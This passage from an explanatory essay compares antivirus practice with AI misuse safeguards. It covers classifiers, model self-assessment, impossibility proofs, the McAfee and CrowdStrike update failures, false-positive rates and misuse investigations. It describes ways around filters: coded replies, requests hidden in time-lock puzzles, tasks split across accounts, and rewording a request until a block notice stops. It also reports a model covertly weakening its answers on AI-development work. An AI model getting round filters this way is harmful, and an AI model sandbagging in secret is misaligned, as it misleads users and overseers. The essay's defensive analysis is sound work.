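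Long projects can also favour the defender. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red-teamer. If a project has ten steps and each requires a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This illustration treats the steps as independent, but a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next. A real attacker could also retry a step or find the missing information elsewhere.

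A developer can look for related requests across a user's conversations, but attackers can spread the requests over several accounts. Anthropic says that people who try to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Someone who wants only ten pieces of code would need far fewer accounts.

### New abilities and new rules

Antivirus vendors also had to expand their protection when viruses spread to Word documents and later to phones, but stealing passwords remained harmful on any device. With language models, a request that was safe to answer last year may become dangerous because a new model can answer it much better.

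For example, when Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 blocks a question about virology or molecular design, the system passes the same question to Opus 5, which may answer it. Anthropic allows this because Opus 5 is less capable in biology and would be less useful to someone making a weapon.

Fable 5 also came with safeguards restricting the development of advanced language models, according to a system card passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects. Anthropic feared that Fable could speed up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Interconnects considers the cybersecurity and biology filters consistent with Anthropic's views but calls these restrictions damaging. People who agree on what counts as malware may disagree completely about restrictions like these.

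Written rules make it easier to respond to new abilities, because Anthropic can add a category to the constitution and generate examples without waiting for an attack. When it narrowed the biology rules in summer 2026, it consulted experts inside and outside the company. But the rules can't cover a new ability until someone realises it is dangerous.

### Checking replies and whole conversations

These differences may well matter less than they seem to. Users can word a request in countless ways, but a useful answer has to contain certain facts, and instructions that leave out an essential step don't work. A filter can check the reply for this essential content, much as a behaviour monitor looks for the actions that malware has to perform.

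Sharma and colleagues used the same idea to grade jailbreaks. For each question, a language model listed the facts a detailed answer would contain, and a grader counted how many appeared in the reply. This worked even when the reply was in another language. They also found that output classifiers did better than input classifiers on jailbreak techniques not in the training data, as one would expect if replies vary less than prompts.

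A model's replies can still vary more than the actions of malware. An attacker can have the model answer in coded language, which is how people got past Anthropic's separate output classifier. The exchange classifier handles many of these cases because the model usually has to learn the code from the conversation, which the classifier can also read. But the classifier may be too weak to decode the reply even when the conversation contains the key.

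One solution is to have the more capable model do the checking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to assess the whole conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm that is, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

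On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't include misuse that both systems missed. A 1% false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic blocking. But the priority scores can help reviewers choose which cases to read first.

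Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is encouraging, because a filter built from a list of known dangers is least likely to notice a new one. They also expect the assessments to improve as the models do. However, an attacker who has persuaded the model that a request is innocent may also have influenced its assessment.

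Checking conversations becomes more like behaviour monitoring when the model works as an agent, running commands and using other software. In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The model carried out most of the operation itself. In such a case, the commands are part of the conversation, so the developer can watch the attack as it happens.

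Checking replies and whole conversations therefore helps a lot against unusual wording, and also helps when an attacker splits a task within one conversation. It helps little when the parts are in different accounts, and it can't determine whether a network test is authorised. The comparison with behaviour monitoring is accurate for an agent that encrypts a stranger's files, but much weaker for a paragraph of biology useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

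### What the impossibility proofs cover

Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without mistakes. Researchers have since proved related results about language-model filters, and each result depends on what the filter has access to and how much computing it can do.

Glukhov and colleagues first apply Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, to code written by language models. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is harmful, so no filter that checks such code can be perfect. Like Cohen's theorem, this rules out only perfect detection. They note that it also strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory.

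Their second result concerns filters that read only the model's reply. It makes three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
2. The user can decode the reply, but the filter does not know the code.
3. A forbidden text remains forbidden when it is in code, as long as the user can decode it.

For any reply that a filter would allow, such as a recipe for soup, some possible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that reply. The filter can't rule out that the user has this code, so it would have to block every reply to guarantee that no forbidden text gets through.

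The proof is sound, but its assumptions are demanding. Few users have a code that turns weapon instructions into a sensible soup recipe, and models make mistakes when they follow complicated codes. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the result does not apply to filters that read the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Their argument about dividing tasks still applies to such filters.

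In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Developers normally want such filters, because a filter that used as much computing power as the model would double the running cost. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

To make a time-lock puzzle, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver receives n and a starting number r, and has to square r t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Each step needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't help.

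The sender, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the power of 2^5, or 32. The sender divides this exponent by (p − 1) × (q − 1), which is 20, and keeps the remainder, 12. Then 2^12 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33, the same answer as the five squarings give. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small, but with primes hundreds of digits long, it replaces a billion squarings with only a few thousand multiplications.

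Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to construct an attack that no fast filter can detect:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. The attacker hides the locked request in an innocent-looking prompt. Wherever several words would fit, the hidden data determines which one to use.
3. The model recovers the data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
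4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, the prompt looks just like an ordinary one.

This proves that such a model can exist if time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, but not that any current model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues had to design a model that looks for hidden puzzles. They accept that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In two further versions, the model and the attacker use encryption keys, and even a filter with more computing power than the model fails.

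The main theorem also assumes that the filter reads only prompts and has no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's filter reads replies as well, and its probe uses the model's internal numbers, so the theorem does not cover the whole system and leaves open whether such a filter can be reliable.

In another theorem, Ball and colleagues show that a model could produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter reads both the prompt and the reply. The theorem requires the harm to be so well hidden that recognising it takes more computing than any practical filter can do. That could apply to a complicated business plan whose bad consequences appear only when someone carries it out, but it fits weapon instructions poorly because an attacker has to be able to read and follow them.

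The proofs therefore give developers a reason to use filters that examine more of the exchange and interpret it better. The main theorem would not apply to a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask how the developer would then ensure that the filter itself behaves well. This question applies directly to self-assessment, where the model is its own filter.

None of the proofs predicts how often a real filter will fail. The practical record is a better guide, and attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add controls on who can use a model and what those users do with it. These controls can limit the damage when a classifier makes a mistake, including mistakes that no amount of training can remove.

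## False positives and the testing of updates before release

Broad detections and hurried releases both make false positives more likely. An antivirus researcher wrote in WeLiveSecurity's *False Positives* (2009) that many people, especially in companies, get angrier about a false positive than about malware the scanner missed. About six months later, a McAfee update disabled computers around the world.

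### McAfee's April 2010 update

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released its daily signature file to business customers. It contained a signature for Wecorl, a minor virus that attacks Windows system files. The signature also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file that runs many background services. McAfee's scanner quarantined or deleted the file, and Windows XP could not start properly without it. IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* describes computers that crashed and restarted repeatedly, most of them with no network connection.

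The fault appeared on computers that ran Windows XP Service Pack 3 and version 8.7 of McAfee's VirusScan, with the setting to scan running programs turned on. McAfee said this setting was off by default, but Centrality, a British network company, found that upgrading McAfee's management software usually left it on.

McAfee admitted in a customer document, quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, that it had not tested the file on that combination of Windows and VirusScan. The company blamed a recent change to its test environment. Jason (2010), an administrator at one of the affected organisations, reports a fuller explanation from a McAfee engineer in the blog post *Follow-up*. An employee had altered the test environment to match a government customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. This account is second-hand, but it fits McAfee's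 public statements.

A whitelist, which lists trusted files that a scanner must never remove, could also have caught the mistake, even without that test. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) notes that vendors were already using whitelists to reduce false positives, and asks why whitelisting had not protected such an important file.

The update spread quickly because McAfee's customers typically set its management software to install new signatures as soon as possible. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told IT World Canada that businesses used to test antivirus updates themselves but had stopped in the previous five years or so because updates came too often for them to keep up.

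The management software could not reverse the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connection (Bruneau, 2010, *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*). Technicians had to repair them one by one. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes per computer. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that one multinational company had 50,000 computers to repair. At 30 minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. A third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency-room patients who did not have traumatic injuries.

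Based on the times that Krebs on Security (2010) published, McAfee removed the file from its download servers for business customers in under five hours. Jason reports that the company had no quick way to recall a file, because it had copied each one to many servers. McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, but one customer can have thousands of computers. Svensson, in *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*, wrote that the update affected at least thousands of computers, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

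McAfee offered to pay reasonable repair costs, which Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called an unusual step for a security company. According to Jason, the offer covered home users, while businesses got a free subscription to a service that checked their McAfee setup. McAfee also planned to control changes to its test environment automatically, test every signature file in three separate places, and set up a laboratory where customers could have updates tested on a copy of their own standard setup.

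False positives continued despite these measures. *Do we need test procedures in our companies before implementing Antivirus signatures?* (Santander Pelaez, 2012) describes another McAfee update, from April 2011, that wrongly flagged part of a business telephone system as a virus.

McAfee also advised customers to delay new updates and let somebody else discover any faults. Jason asked what would happen if everybody did this. The faults would appear later, on everyone's computers at once. A vendor can avoid this by sending each update to a small group of computers first and checking that they still work before updating the rest.

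### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

The security company CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon program, which monitors behaviour on customers' computers, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

But CrowdStrike had a separate process for updating the patterns of suspicious behaviour that Falcon looks for. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that it sent these out as data files so that it could respond to new attacks without changing the program. It did not release them in stages, so a customer who deliberately ran an older version of Falcon could still receive the newest patterns immediately.

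The fault had been in Falcon since February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), its definition listed 21 pieces of information about each event, but Falcon supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every pattern accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it.

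On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern for its Falcon software that required a particular value for the 21st item in a list. The list had only 20 items, so Falcon read memory beyond its end. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike missed several chances to catch this. Its automatic validator checked the new pattern as if Falcon would supply 21 items. All 12 automated test cases for the new type accepted any value for the 21st item. Falcon lacked a basic check to stop it reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike did not run the new pattern in Falcon before releasing it, partly because four earlier patterns of the same type had worked, but none of those four had used the 21st item.

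CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, just under 1% of the total, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew its file much faster than McAfee had, but this helped only the computers that had not yet received it. About 99% of the computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

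This was a failure of testing and release rather than a false positive, because Falcon had not mistaken anything harmless for an attack. CrowdStrike also had little reason to hurry, since it wanted the new patterns to collect information about possible new attack techniques. It could have released them over several days without making its customers much less secure.

Within about a week, CrowdStrike had added the missing check to Falcon and created a test that compares the number of items a pattern type expects with the number Falcon supplies. It now tests all new patterns before release and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

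### Staged release and its cost

CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small "canary" group of computers first, then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step, it waits and collects data on crashes, false positives and slow performance. If it had sent the July file to only 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

But everyone in the later rings waits longer for protection. In the earlier exposure-window example, attacks cost a vendor's customers $10,000 an hour. Suppose the vendor releases 1,000 updates, each against an attack of this size, and one of them disables 50,000 computers. If each computer takes half an hour to repair at $50 an hour, the repairs cost $1.25 million. Testing every update on 1% of the computers for an hour first would save nearly all of that, but the extra attacks would cost almost $10 million.

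On these numbers, the vendor should not delay every update. But if only one update in ten is urgent, delaying just the other nine avoids most of the repair costs and loses little protection. The calculation leaves out closed emergency rooms and grounded flights, which would justify longer waits.

In September 2024, Microsoft met with security vendors to discuss how to release updates gradually and how to pause or reverse them, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). It then required members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership programme for antivirus vendors, to release security updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Members must also test their incident response plans.

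David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that vendors who fail to meet the requirements cannot be partners and lose the access that partners get. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, he says that dozens of vendors now comply and others are still working to. He also stresses that each ring needs a good mix of locations and hardware. McAfee's failure shows why, because it would not have appeared in a first ring that lacked the one combination of Windows version, scanner version and setting that triggered it.

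Microsoft, which competes with many of these vendors through Defender, also stages Defender's updates. It suggests that organisations put their less valuable computers in the groups that receive updates earlier. Some vendors have published their procedures. Total Defense's *Safe Deployment Practices*, for example, describes internal tests, a small pilot, a gradual rollout and then a broad release. Such documents show that vendors have adopted the method, but not how many faulty updates it has stopped.

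### Why most blocked requests are harmless

An AI developer can also release a filter in stages, but even a filter that works as intended will block many harmless requests, because attacks are rare. Imagine a service that receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest:

attacks stopped = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

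harmless requests blocked = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

share of blocks that are correct = 950 / (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.94%

The filter judges 99.9% of harmless requests correctly, yet more than 99 out of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. This table shows how the result changes with the filter's accuracy:

| Attacks caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Attacks stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
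|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 100,000 | 0.94% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 100,000 | 0.98% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 990 | 200,000 | 0.49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of blocks that are correct. At least half would be correct only if the filter wrongly blocked no more than about one harmless request in 105,000. An update that raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% but doubles the false-positive rate stops 40 more attacks and blocks 100,000 more harmless requests, or 2,500 for each extra attack stopped. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the attacks could lead to a biological weapon, but probably not if they produce spam.

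A developer needs a lot of test data to measure such small error rates. On 5,000 harmless prompts, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about 5 mistakes, and one with a rate of 0.15% makes 7 or 8. Chance could easily produce that difference. On a million prompts, the figures are 1,000 and 1,500, and the developer can be confident that the second filter is worse.

The labels also have to be accurate. Swanda and colleagues note that a test is useless if the people or models labelling the prompts make mistakes more often than the filter is allowed to. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of a million harmless prompts as harmful, the test data contains 10,000 errors, ten times as many as the filter's false positives.

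Antivirus vendors have an advantage in preventing false positives because their customers mostly run the same files. Svchost.exe was on every Windows XP computer, so McAfee could have protected all of them by adding one file to a whitelist. People rarely send a language model exactly the same long request, so a developer can't list the harmless ones in advance. But wrongly flagging a common file can disable thousands of computers at once, whereas wrongly flagging an unusual request affects one user.

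### How Cisco releases a new filter

Swanda and colleagues cite the McAfee and CrowdStrike failures among their reasons for building a careful release system at Cisco. The system never edits a filter that customers are using. Cisco installs each new version beside the old one and decides which version handles each customer's requests. A new classifier goes through these steps:

1. Cisco runs the new version on a large set of stored prompts and compares its verdicts with those of the current version.
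2. Security analysts and the classifier's developers review the differences. If the new version repeatedly blocks one kind of harmless prompt, they can correct this with a text rule.
3. The new version runs in "shadow mode" beside the current one. It scores requests, but its verdicts have no effect on users.
4. Cisco checks how many prompts the new version flags, how many attacks it catches and how many harmless prompts it would block.
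5. If the results are good enough, Cisco moves customers to the new version gradually. It keeps the old version running and can switch them back immediately.

Text rules go through a shorter process. Cisco checks a new rule against stored prompts, then tests the whole filter with the rule included. The second test is quick because Cisco can reuse the unchanged classifier's saved scores. Shadow mode is optional for these updates.

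Shadow mode would not have prevented CrowdStrike's failure. The July patterns were already meant only to collect information, but they crashed computers when Falcon used them. Shadow mode is safer for a language-model filter than for security software that runs inside a customer's operating system, because the filter runs on servers, where a developer can isolate the new version so that a crash does not interrupt the old one.

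Shadow mode still misses some mistakes. If the new version flags twice as many prompts, someone has to read a sample to find out whether the extra ones are attacks or harmless requests. For customers who keep their prompts private, Cisco has to rely on artificial or previously collected ones, which may not include unusual but legitimate uses. Attackers also can't react to a filter until it starts blocking them, so a good result in shadow mode is weak evidence of how long the filter will stay effective.

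### What a wrongful block costs

McAfee's customers lost the use of whole computers, and the damage remained after the company withdrew the update. When a developer switches back to an earlier filter, the next request works normally and nobody has to repair anything. But a filter's ordinary false positives continue every day. If a user loses five minutes to each of the 100,000 blocked requests in the example, the total is about 8,300 hours a day. Over three days, that adds up to 25,000 hours, as much time as repairs took at the multinational company hit by McAfee's update.

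These small losses are also easier to overlook. So many McAfee customers complained that the company's support forum went down the same day. When an AI filter blocks a harmless question, the user may just reword it or try another company's model, so the developer may never hear about the mistake.

Developers can reduce the harm from each wrongful block. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it promised to notify users whenever the filter blocked a request and to send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user then gets a weaker answer instead of none. If this cuts the time lost per block from five minutes to one, the daily total in the example falls from 8,300 hours to about 1,700. But the older model is little help to someone who needed Fable's greater abilities.

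Vetted users can get looser filters through Mythos 5, but few of the programmers whose work Fable's filter interrupted had access to it in June 2026.

Many people complained about Fable's safeguards that month. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had found the model too restrictive even before Anthropic added the classifier against Amazon's jailbreak. The complaints don't show how common wrongful blocks were, since people who had no trouble with the filter had little reason to write about it.

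The strongest criticism concerned a hidden restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable deliberately gave weaker answers when it detected work on advanced AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service that receives 100 million.

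AI researchers, including some who specialise in safety and usually agree with Anthropic, objected within hours of the launch. They argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. The next day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding a restriction makes its false positives much more harmful. A researcher who receives a weakened answer may trust it and build on it, and can't report the filter's mistake without knowing about it. But a visible notice helps attackers. The criminals who used Scan4you changed their malware until no scanner detected it, and someone looking for a jailbreak can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Developers can make this harder without misleading honest users by limiting repeated attempts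 or suspending accounts that trigger many blocks.

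## What vendors and developers can see of an attack

When someone keeps rewording a blocked request, the AI developer's servers record every attempt. An antivirus vendor has no such record of an attacker's preparations. It learns about new malware largely from telemetry, the data its installed products send back, and those products encounter an attack only when it reaches a customer's computer.

### What installed scanners report

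An antivirus program with a cloud service can send its vendor an unfamiliar file's hash, a description of the file and a record of what the file did when run. A single report is often weak evidence, so the vendor's servers combine it with reports from other computers to find the file's prevalence, meaning how many computers have it and for how long.

Suppose a program changes a Windows setting so that it starts with the computer. It is probably ordinary software if ten million computers have had the same file for two years, but the vendor has good reason to investigate if 4,000 computers all reported it for the first time in the past hour. These counts help less when an attacker changes the file for every victim, because each copy then appears on only one computer. The vendor has to notice that many different files behave in the same way.

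Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how Defender's cloud service blocked a new ransomware variant within seconds. In the rare cases where the first analysis is inconclusive, further automatic checks can protect customers within minutes.

An outbreak of Dofoil, a Trojan horse that installs other malware, shows how these checks work together. Just before noon Pacific time on 6 March 2018, Defender blocked more than 80,000 instances of new Dofoil variants, which were trying to use people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Microsoft's *Behavior monitoring combined with machine learning spoils a massive Dofoil coin mining* (2018) gives the sequence of events:

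1. Defender's behaviour monitor noticed the unusual way the malware made sure it would keep running, and reported this to Microsoft's servers.
2. Within milliseconds, machine-learning models that use only a description of the file and its behaviour began blocking it.
3. Seconds later, models that examine the file itself confirmed the verdict.
4. Within minutes, models that use the results of running the file added further confirmation, and another system alerted staff to a possible outbreak.

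Over the next 12 hours, Microsoft recorded more than 400,000 instances, 73% of them in Russia. It also sent new protection to customers' computers within 15 minutes of identifying the outbreak. By comparison, the fastest vendor took more than ten hours to release an update against the Sober.C worm in 2003.

However, the attack had begun several weeks before the first report, when attackers tampered with a software update. Microsoft later traced the outbreak to that update. The 400,000 instances include only those that Defender detected, not any infections it missed.

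### What developers see on their own servers

The developer of a hosted language model receives every prompt, generates every answer and can link both to an account. Criminals could use Scan4you to test malware without antivirus vendors finding out, but anyone testing a jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude has to send it to a service that runs Anthropic's filter.

For example, an AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's internal reasoning, which the company could use to train its own model. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic could see which techniques the company had tried and which had worked, but this did not stop the larger campaign from starting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case and many others from December 2025 to August 2026.

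An AI developer can sometimes watch attackers prepare malware to get past antivirus software, while an antivirus vendor would normally see only the finished file. A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rebuild it until it was no longer detectable. Anthropic eventually disrupted the operation, but the group had stolen email records from at least eight organisations.

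A developer may also learn what an attacker did after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on such campaigns, and those reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

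Developers often see the planning of an attack but not its results. Anthropic notes that social media companies usually notice an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see people preparing it. After the campaign starts, Anthropic has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. OpenAI has a similar problem with scams. Messages from one group of scammers suggested it was dealing with hundreds of victims at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

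### Searching logs without reading every conversation

Most conversations in a developer's logs come from ordinary users, and there are far too many for staff to read. *Clio* (2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations while protecting users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy, describes its main steps:

1. A language model extracts what the user wanted from each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
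2. The system groups similar requests into clusters.
3. It removes clusters that contain few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model grades the summary of each remaining cluster from 1 to 5 for privacy. A summary that contains names or locations gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.

Such a system can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to search for. For instance, if hundreds of users ask for nearly identical fake product reviews, their requests should form a cluster. But the third step also removes rare activity, so a single person working on a biological weapon would probably not appear in the results. Developers need other tools to find these cases, such as classifiers or the self-assessments that Claude now writes after each reply.

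The privacy protection also depends on language models to remove personal details and recognise any that remain, and the models can make mistakes. *CLIOPATRA* examines how someone could extract private information from the summaries.

### Investigations and account bans

According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic finds misuse through its own detection tools, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

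One blocked request can lead developers to a much larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. A military institute was to carry out the project, which involved making the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, since such research can also help develop vaccines.

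Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that had disguised the users' location. The platform's operator regained access within days.

The main weakness of a ban is that the user can return with a new account, whereas a malware signature keeps blocking the same file whoever sends it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers trying to use a public program that registers premium AI accounts automatically. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities and quickly switched to another set when Anthropic banned them. Anthropic therefore tries to link such accounts to one organisation and ban them together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

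Developers can sometimes also disrupt malware that is already on a victim's device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers had begun using malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour as it runs. A later example, PROMPTSPY, sends a description of an Android phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions on where to tap. If Google disables the malware's access to Gemini, the malware can no longer get these instructions. Google disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY, but the malware lets its operators replace a blocked access key remotely.

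Misuse reports show that developers can uncover serious operations, but not what share they find. Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel ones.

### How attackers hide from developers

Some businesses pay for a service with zero data retention, under which the AI developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. This protects confidential work but prevents the developer from searching old conversations for misuse. The platform that served the life scientists used such a service to hide their questions. Anthropic's filter could still block some requests as they arrived, and the platform's developers described their customers as sensitive to these blocks. Anthropic's decision to store all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days should make it easier to search past conversations for misuse.

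Customers can also reach a model through a cloud company or another reseller. The developer may see only the reseller's account and not know who wrote each prompt. Anthropic found one unauthorised reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If Anthropic treated these messages as one person's activity, it could easily misjudge what each customer was doing.

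Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. A developer may therefore learn nothing from the name on an account about the person who wrote the prompt.

Attackers can also use stolen API keys, the access codes that companies' programs use to call a model. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist collected keys that companies had accidentally exposed online. The attacker switched between them, which mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. A developer can disable a stolen key, but this also interrupts the legitimate owner's work.

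Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using relay software that combines accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. This can hide individual users' patterns from the developers. The group suggests developers look for network data associated with these relays, which could reveal their use even when no single prompt looks suspicious.

Attackers can also split an operation across several developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users who apparently combined its models with those of another US developer for surveillance work. Later that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a probable Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

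A network of fake dating apps did this on a large scale. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people who talked to at least 25,000 users. Another company's model suggested messages for human workers, who also made video calls to convince users that the profiles were real. A third model created profile pictures. Anthropic says Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the operators were deceiving users to make money.

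A good filter can make an operation harder to see. The platform for life scientists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude was likely to refuse, so Anthropic received more of the harmless-looking requests and fewer of those most likely to prompt an investigation.

### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to ban. An attacker can test jailbreaks in private, much as Scan4you's customers tested malware, or train the model to stop refusing. Even if the developer releases a safer version, the attacker can keep using the old one.

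Antivirus software also runs on other people's computers, but its users want protection and let the vendor update it. An attacker has no reason to install a better filter on a model or to report what the model is doing.

Developers can still find indirect evidence that someone is using a locally installed model. The ChatGPT user who worked on covert campaigns mentioned such models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI could learn about this use because the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports. If the user had edited those reports with a local model too, OpenAI would not have seen this evidence.

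Attack code can also show signs that an AI model helped write it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals had a program that exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get around two-factor authentication. The code had unusually thorough explanations and an invented severity score, so Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped write it, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Google had not seen the conversation that produced the code, but it still worked with the maker of the vulnerable software to disrupt the planned attack.

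Defenders can still stop some cyberattacks that involve open-weight models, because the attack has to reach someone's computer, where a scanner may detect it. They have no equivalent scanner for someone who uses biology instructions in a laboratory.

### Why prompts are hard to match

Two antivirus vendors can check whether they have the same malicious file by comparing hashes, without showing each other the file. A match is almost certainly correct.

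Hashes work much less well for prompts. "Write a poem about a kettle" and "Compose a verse about a kettle" ask for almost the same thing but have unrelated hashes. Attackers change malware too, but many victims may still receive identical files. With a language model, each user can reword a jailbreak, attach a different request to it or spread it over several messages.

Developers could compare the full text of prompts instead, but prompts often contain private information. The filter may also have flagged an innocent user by mistake. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, explain that privacy rules can even prevent different services within one company from sharing prompts. An attack that one service has discovered may then go unnoticed in another for months. The three authors, who work at Microsoft, propose a fingerprint that represents a prompt's meaning:

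1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with general labels.
2. A model converts the text into a list of numbers that represent its meaning. Gill and colleagues used 768 numbers in some of their tests.
3. The software replaces each positive number with 1 and all others with 0.
4. It randomly flips some of these bits to make the original prompt harder to reconstruct.

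A service can send this fingerprint to others, which compare it with fingerprints of their own prompts by counting the bits that differ. The chance of keeping each bit unchanged is:

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

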